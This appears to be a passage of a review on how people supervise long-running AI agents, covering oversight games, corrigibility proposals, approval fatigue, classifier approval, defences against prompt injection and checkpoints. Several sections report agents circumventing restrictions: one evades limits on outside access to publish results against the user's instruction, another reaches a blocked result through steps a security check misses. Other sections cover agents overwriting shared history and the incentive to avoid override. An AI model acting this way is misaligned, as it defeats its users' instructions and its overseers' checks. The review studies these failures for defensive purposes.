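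In both theorems, the person has a choice at every step. In the grid, the agent still asked at more than a quarter of steps. At one step a second, that would be 17 requests a minute to a supervisor who gives two commands.

A more serious problem is that the table has no column for an absent person. The nearest equivalent is "trust", under which a request leads to the proposed action anyway. If a person were available at each of the three lava crossings with an independent probability of 90%, the agent would face at least one crossing with nobody available in 27% of runs, even if it always asked. Unless the agent could avoid those crossings, no pair of policies would then be completely safe, and the second theorem would not apply.

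A designer can repair this by adding a column in which an unanswered request makes the agent hold still or take some other safe action. Safe policies then exist wherever such an action is available, which is close to what Zilberstein requires of a strong semi-autonomous system. The first theorem is easier to extend to random turns. It still holds as long as the state records whether the person is available and both players share a reward, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

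### A request that carries information

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) adds private information on both sides of this game. The person knows her own preferences, and the robot knows how good its proposed action is. Each round presents a new situation unaffected by earlier actions, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to the operator if the rack is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot can tell whether the rack is sound, but the operator knows only that 30% of such racks are faulty. On average, the action is worth $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$ to her, so she would let the robot go ahead. Making a request subtracts 100 from the payoff. If she treats a request as routine, it changes nothing,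 so the robot has no reason to make one, and a faulty rack collapses.

If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when the rack is faulty, she can infer the fault from the request. She then stops the robot, and the average gain is 96. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that this operator would want to stop a dangerous grasp is above $100/840 \approx 12\%$; in the example it is 50%. The failure occurs only while the operator puts the probability of a fault below about 34%. Above that, she would intervene even without the hint.

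An agent should request approval rarely enough that its operator considers each request, because an operator whose robot asks about every shelf learns to approve without looking.

Tong's operator gets a turn in every round, but in one version a request changes only what she does in the next round, so the first dangerous grasp still goes ahead. Always asking about faulty racks is then better than never asking only if the chance that she would want to stop the grasp exceeds the 12% threshold divided by the discount factor per round. With rounds 30 seconds apart and a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the threshold rises to 16%. If the rounds are more than about three and a half minutes apart, it exceeds 100%, and the robot has no reason to ask. The operator could still learn about faulty racks by watching them collapse.

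### An agent that always waits for approval

Nobody would have to rely on such calculations if the agent valued deferring more than its task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an agent this way. A corrigible agent accepts shutdown and correction, and tries neither to prevent nor to cause its own shutdown. Nayebi gives it five separate utilities, in order of priority:

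1. Wait for the person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that remove future options.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with the weights far enough apart that no gain in a lower-priority utility can make up for a loss in a higher-priority one. Suppose the task utility lies between −30 and 30 and has a weight of 1. Nayebi's conditions then require a weight above 120 for the first utility, which is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. Acting without approval instead of waiting therefore lowers the sum by more than 240, while the task utility can raise it by at most 60.

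In a single round, this agent's best policy is provably to wait for approval whenever it can, whatever private information each side has and even if the person makes mistakes. A multi-round theorem limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, while allowing for errors in learning the five utilities.

The multi-round theorem covers less than it seems to. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights and the largest possible weighted task utility. The third margin is smaller than the fourth weight, $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$. So

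$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max} > \frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha_4$$

which holds only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. The theorem thus applies only to agents that give a reward one round away less than a ninth of its weight, and such agents hardly plan ahead at all. At 0.99 a second, rounds would have to be more than 218 seconds apart. The separate guarantee of net benefit to the person is narrower still. As stated, it needs the agent to earn the highest possible task utility in every round, with no learning error.

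The main objection is that the agent waits too much when commands are rare. The person in Nayebi's model replies in every round. If the inspection robot needed approval for each half-metre move and got one approval every 30 seconds, it would take ten minutes instead of 20 seconds to reach a gauge 10 metres away. Approving a whole option, such as "read the east gauge", would remove the delay, but the proof would then have to cover everything the robot might do on the way.

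The ranking also gives little guidance when the agent cannot wait, for example when the radio link is down. Acting and switching off both score −1 on the first utility, so the choice depends on the lower-ranked utilities. Nayebi acknowledges that the approach depends on measuring honesty and impact reliably, and that current methods work for short conversations but not yet for agents that run for hours.

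### Override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that for an agent with a settled goal, the possibility of an override is a cost whatever the goal is. Let $X^*$ be how far the agent expects to achieve its goal if nobody ever intervenes, $v$ the probability that somebody does, and $L$ the average loss when they do. The agent then expects to achieve

$$X^* - vL$$

A lower $v$ is better for the agent as long as $L$ is positive. This assumes that the goal takes time and needs the agent to keep running, and that people's ability to intervene, the resources they supply and the loss per intervention stay the same as $v$ changes.

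Clark also argues that a benevolent goal doesn't remove the incentive. An agent whose goal requires people to flourish has no reason to get rid of them, but it may still achieve that goal better if they intervene less. The exceptions are goals that count people's control over the agent as part of people's welfare, or that forbid the agent from violating that control. An agent with the incentive may still not act on it, because reducing the chance of an override may set back its goal more than it helps.

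The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent is "settled", which Clark uses to mean that the agent sees no corrective value in an override, either as information about its goal or as a way to catch its own errors. Clark acknowledges that an agent that does expect useful corrections can have a negative $L$, in which case it gains from oversight. In the valve example, if one closure in five is cancelled at random, $L$ is 2 and oversight leaves the robot 0.4 worse off. If the same number of cancellations falls exactly on the mistakes, $L$ is −30 and oversight leaves the robot 6 better off. Clark describes the basic claim as nearly true by definition once its conditions are in place, but the argument can't show how many real agents meet those conditions.

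This argument requires only a probability of intervention over the whole job, so it applies directly to rare commands, unlike the proofs in which the person gets a turn at every step. Suppose commands arrive at random every 30 seconds on average and 1% of them cancel the job. A 30-second job then has about a 1% chance of cancellation, and an hour-long job has about a 70% chance. If commands come once an hour on average instead, the chance for the hour-long job falls to about 1%. A settled agent then has much less to gain from avoiding its supervisor, but the supervisor has far fewer chances to correct it.

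## Software agents that people check from time to time

A coding agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model chooses a tool call, such as reading a file, running a program or sending a message. Ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next call. The person who started the agent may watch, do other work or go home. The parts of the decision models have fairly clear counterparts here:

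| In the decision models | In a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Action | One tool call |
| Command that sets a goal | A prompt, such as "fix the login bug" |
| Command that lasts one step | Approval of a single tool call |
| Command with a duration | Permission to run certain programs until the session ends |
| Command with no expiry | A permission saved in a settings file |
| Request for a decision | A question to the user, or a prompt for approval |
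| Default behaviour | What the software does if nobody answers |

Tool calls take from a fraction of a second to hours, so a semi-Markov model fits better than one with equal time steps. The agent also observes only the files and messages it has opened, which makes the problem partially observable.

Command duration is harder to represent. In the planning models, a restriction stays in the state until a rule removes it. In a language-model agent, a restriction is usually a sentence in a growing text, and it works only as long as the agent keeps acting on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A restriction can therefore lapse without anyone deciding to lift it. If a ban on touching the customer database had a one-in-a-thousand chance of lapsing at each tool call, it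 would have a 37% chance of still working after 1,000 calls.

OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions for longer. A designer can also build instructions into the software around the model. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave new teams of coding agents the working rules of an earlier team. The new teams' code passed 25.4% of checks without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the surrounding software also applied them. Agents wrote these rules, mostly about reviewing and testing code, so the experiment doesn't show how much more reliable a person's safety restriction would become if built into software the same way.

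The decision models assume that only the supervisor gives commands, but a language-model agent also reads web pages, emails and manuals that contain instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user told the agent to post its results only in the company's chat, while the benchmark's instructions said to publish them. The agent spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then published the results.

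### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures. It draws on records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and on 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. It measures turns, which start when Claude Code begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. If turn lengths followed an exponential distribution with the same median, the 99.9th percentile would be only about seven and a half minutes. A planner that assumed a constant chance of human contact would therefore badly underestimate the longest absences.

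People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the heaviest users may have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

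Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another Claude model classified these stops and interruptions, and the data don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

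Other kinds of agents often work for shorter stretches before a person steps in. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. Their main results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for agents in general.

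In the same survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, based on 53 answers. This is how long people will wait for the agent, not how long the supervisor takes to respond. It suggests that many agents have time to ask a question. In 15 of the 20 interviewed cases, the agent could work in the background, and some agents handled requests in hourly or overnight batches.

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes on their own projects with their usual agents. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they had supervised. The resulting framework replaces Sheridan's five stages with seven. It makes waiting its own stage and separates reviewing finished work from monitoring. It also adds a stage for updating "assets", in which developers turn guidance they keep repeating into something later sessions can reuse. The researchers also found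 Reddit discussions in which developers put most of their effort into planning and had other agents do some of the checking. The observed sessions were too short to show how people supervise an agent that works overnight.

### Approval fatigue

When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, people start approving without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people aren't reading, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything, though a plan may also give them more to disagree with.

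The later post describes an experiment that gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

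An approval carries almost no information if the user rarely catches dangerous commands. Suppose that 1% of an agent's proposed commands are dangerous and that the user never refuses a safe one. If the user catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands, an approved command still has a 0.87% chance of being dangerous. If the user catches 5%, the chance is 0.95%. The off-switch game assumes a rational person who allows only good actions, so it is a poor model of a user answering their fiftieth prompt.

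Ordinary users may well catch a higher share of dangerous commands, because the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code and Anthropic sells an automatic alternative to these prompts. But if the catch rate does fall during a session, showing users fewer prompts can catch more dangerous commands. A filter that shows only a few prompts, and so keeps the user's catch rate at 17% instead of 5%, does better than showing every prompt as long as it selects more than 29% of the dangerous commands.

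Many users avoid the permission prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The shell-command rules don't expire, and a user who wrote one for a single afternoon's work may later forget that it is still in effect.

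Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage also builds up over months, because extended use of automation weakens the attention and skills that a supervisor needs. Bainbridge gave a similar warning in 1983. They propose deliberate friction at important decisions, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating supervisors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw on earlier research and don't test these measures. Rotation has a drawback for long tasks, because the new supervisor has to learn what the agent has been doing.

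### Reviewing too late

A supervisor who reviews the work afterwards doesn't have to keep answering prompts, but may find a mistake too late to prevent it. This is less serious for an edit to a program, which a developer can usually reverse, than for an email to a customer, which can't be recalled even if there is a complete record of sending it.

Public documents about agents describe records much more often than ways to stop or repair an action. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but only 6 clearly showed where a checkpoint came, and only 2 clearly showed how to recover from a wrong action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail. They measured only what is public, so companies may have checkpoints and recovery methods they don't describe.

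Periodic review is also dull. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor read anonymous records of at least five conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two rounds of workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

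The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything, partly because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. A new filter made the work more interesting by letting them choose which conversations to read, and they valued sharing examples with each other. But they were still unsure whether the work mattered.

The assistant only chatted, so nobody had to undo a tool call, and eight tutors are too few to support statistical conclusions. Periodic review can also miss rare errors. If every student had one conversation a week and the tutors read 40 different ones, they saw about a quarter of the conversations and would probably have missed an error that occurred only once.

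### Leaving approval to another model

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic has a second model approve tool calls in the user's place. This model, a classifier, reads the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When it blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user. If the agent is running without a user to ask, the software ends the process.

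The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands from the experiment with paid testers. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding a tester's check would have raised the total to just 943. Willison (2026) comments on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points to the 11% of commands it allowed. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attacks, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

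Performance was weaker on real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. In the earlier engineering post, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 such actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses the developers examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history, and approval of one action doesn't cover the next similar one.

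These are mistakes about what a command covers and how long it lasts. A permission stored as "may delete the three branches listed at 10:15, once" would leave much less to interpretation than one the classifier has to infer from conversation, but somebody would have to state it that precisely.

### Approval only outside a policy

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent meant to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Prudentia reduces interruptions by consulting a person only when an action falls outside an explicit information-flow policy.

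Every piece of data carries labels that show whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data is untrusted too. A consequential action needs a person's approval unless the agent chose it using only trusted data, or the action sends data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Untrusted text stays in a sealed variable, which the planner can pass to other tools without reading it. If the planner opens the variable, everything it decides afterwards becomes untrusted. Prudentia takes these rules into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse the text, which makes the text trusted.

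Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential action. Without endorsement, the agent needs ten approvals. If each answer takes 20 minutes and the agent can do nothing else meanwhile, it waits 200 minutes, compared with 20 if the user endorses the email once. But an endorsement lasts, so a user who misses a malicious instruction in the email gets no further prompt at which to catch it.

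Kolluri and colleagues count interventions in two ways. Let $\tau_i$ be the agent's sequence of tool calls on task $i$, $v(\tau_i)$ the number of those calls that need approval, and $n$ the number of tasks. Then

$$\text{HITL load}=\sum_{i:\ \tau_i\text{ succeeds}} v(\tau_i),\qquad \text{TCR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{i:\tau_i\text{ succeeds and } v(\tau_i)\le k\}\Big|$$

The first measure, in which HITL stands for "human in the loop", is the total number of approvals in successful tasks. The second, the task completion rate at $k$ (TCR@$k$), is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals. TCR@0 is the share it can complete while the supervisor is away.

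They tested four designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the underlying model, the averages over five runs were:

| Design | Total approvals in successful tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Approval only outside the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
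| FIDES, which also seals untrusted text | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The approval totals exclude failed tasks, so an agent can lower its total by failing more often, but a difference of 2.5 points is far too small to explain a drop of nearly half. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Its tasks were easy to separate from untrusted text because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post.

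The policy is a strong defence against hidden instructions if the labels are right, and, unlike a human reviewer, it isn't affected by fatigue. But it doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent deletes the wrong ones, the policy allows the deletion because the request came from a trusted person.

Kolluri and colleagues also counted approvals from records of the agent's actions and assumed that a person would stop any harmful call. Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands, so that assumption should be tested with people. The measures also don't include how long an approval takes, so one that arrives in a second counts the same as one that arrives the next morning.

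### Pausing before a step that can't be undone

An agent could work freely on anything reversible and wait for a person only before actions it can't undo, such as making a payment or sending a message. Shi and DiFranzo argue for checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects someone other than the user.

Agents that pause only before irreversible tool calls could pause rarely. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls would pause less than once on average, instead of up to 100 times. If irreversible calls occur independently, 45% of such runs would need no pause.

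The agent or the surrounding software first has to recognise which steps are irreversible. The 0.8% figure is itself a model's judgment, made without seeing everything that happened downstream. According to Anthropic's engineering post, agents sometimes mistake a shared resource for a test copy, and an agent that does so won't pause before deleting it. Harm can also come from many small steps that are each reversible. When the agent does pause, it has to wait, so the waiting rule applies, except that acting without an answer is rarely acceptable.

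### Limits agreed in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that people do more of their supervising before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. Approving every reply could take her as much work as handling the correspondence herself, but if she reviewed only general patterns, she might not notice a breach of confidence until the damage was done.

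She therefore gives the agent a "normative agenda" containing rules, constraints, values and conditions under which it must consult her. The agent works within the agenda. Afterwards, she inspects the records and the agent's reasons, then revises the agenda for the next run. This resembles the advance control directives Devitt proposed for weapons, but with more emphasis on revision.

The approach suits long absences, because the person does the thinking when she has time for it. Users are more willing to reject plans than single commands, which fits the idea, but they can reject a plan without noticing a danger in it. The agenda can fail if she leaves out something important, the system translates her wishes badly, the agent doesn't comply, or her inspection misses the problem. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge the danger of an illusion of control, where she believes the agenda gives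 her more influence than it does. Their argument is philosophical and includes no experiment, and the tutors' experience suggests that the inspection stage will be hard to keep up.

### Single actions and whole sequences

OpenAI had to change how it judged an agent's behaviour after using a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that earlier tests had not covered. It often kept trying to get round restrictions at which earlier models gave up. In one case, a security check blocked a step, and the model reached the same result through a series of steps that the check didn't detect.

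OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, as of 20 July 2026, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

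This is the company's own account, and it gives no detection or false-alarm rates, but it does show why approving actions one at a time can fail even when the checker is attentive. Suppose that one run in a thousand is heading for something the user has forbidden, and that each step is 1.5 times as likely in such a run as in an ordinary one. Seeing one step raises the probability that the run is heading for something forbidden from 0.1% to 0.15%, which would not justify an interruption. If the steps count as independent evidence, ten raise it to 5.5% and twenty to 77%.

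However, the agent may already have done the damage by the twentieth step, so a sequence monitor doesn't replace a pause before an irreversible step. Longer runs also give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and OpenAI says it is still tuning its deliberately cautious first version to interrupt less.

Most of the decision models would need a change to represent a ban on a sequence of actions. In an MDP, a list of forbidden actions rules out each action based only on the current state. To forbid a sequence, the designer has to either include enough of the agent's past actions in the state or write the rule in a language that covers whole histories, such as temporal logic.

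### Models without a test on these agents

Few researchers have tested their planning models on language-model agents that work for hours under a real supervisor. To use Scerri and colleagues' transfer-of-control strategies with such agents, a designer would need to know how long users take to answer, which can't be inferred from turn lengths. Al-Husseini and colleagues didn't test their random-contact model on such agents. Yan and colleagues tested their handover policy without real supervisors, as did Overman and Bayati with their oversight game.

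The competence-aware system of Basich and colleagues would be especially risky to use unchanged in software agents, because it would learn from a user who approves 97% of prompts without reading them that it hardly ever needs to ask for approval.
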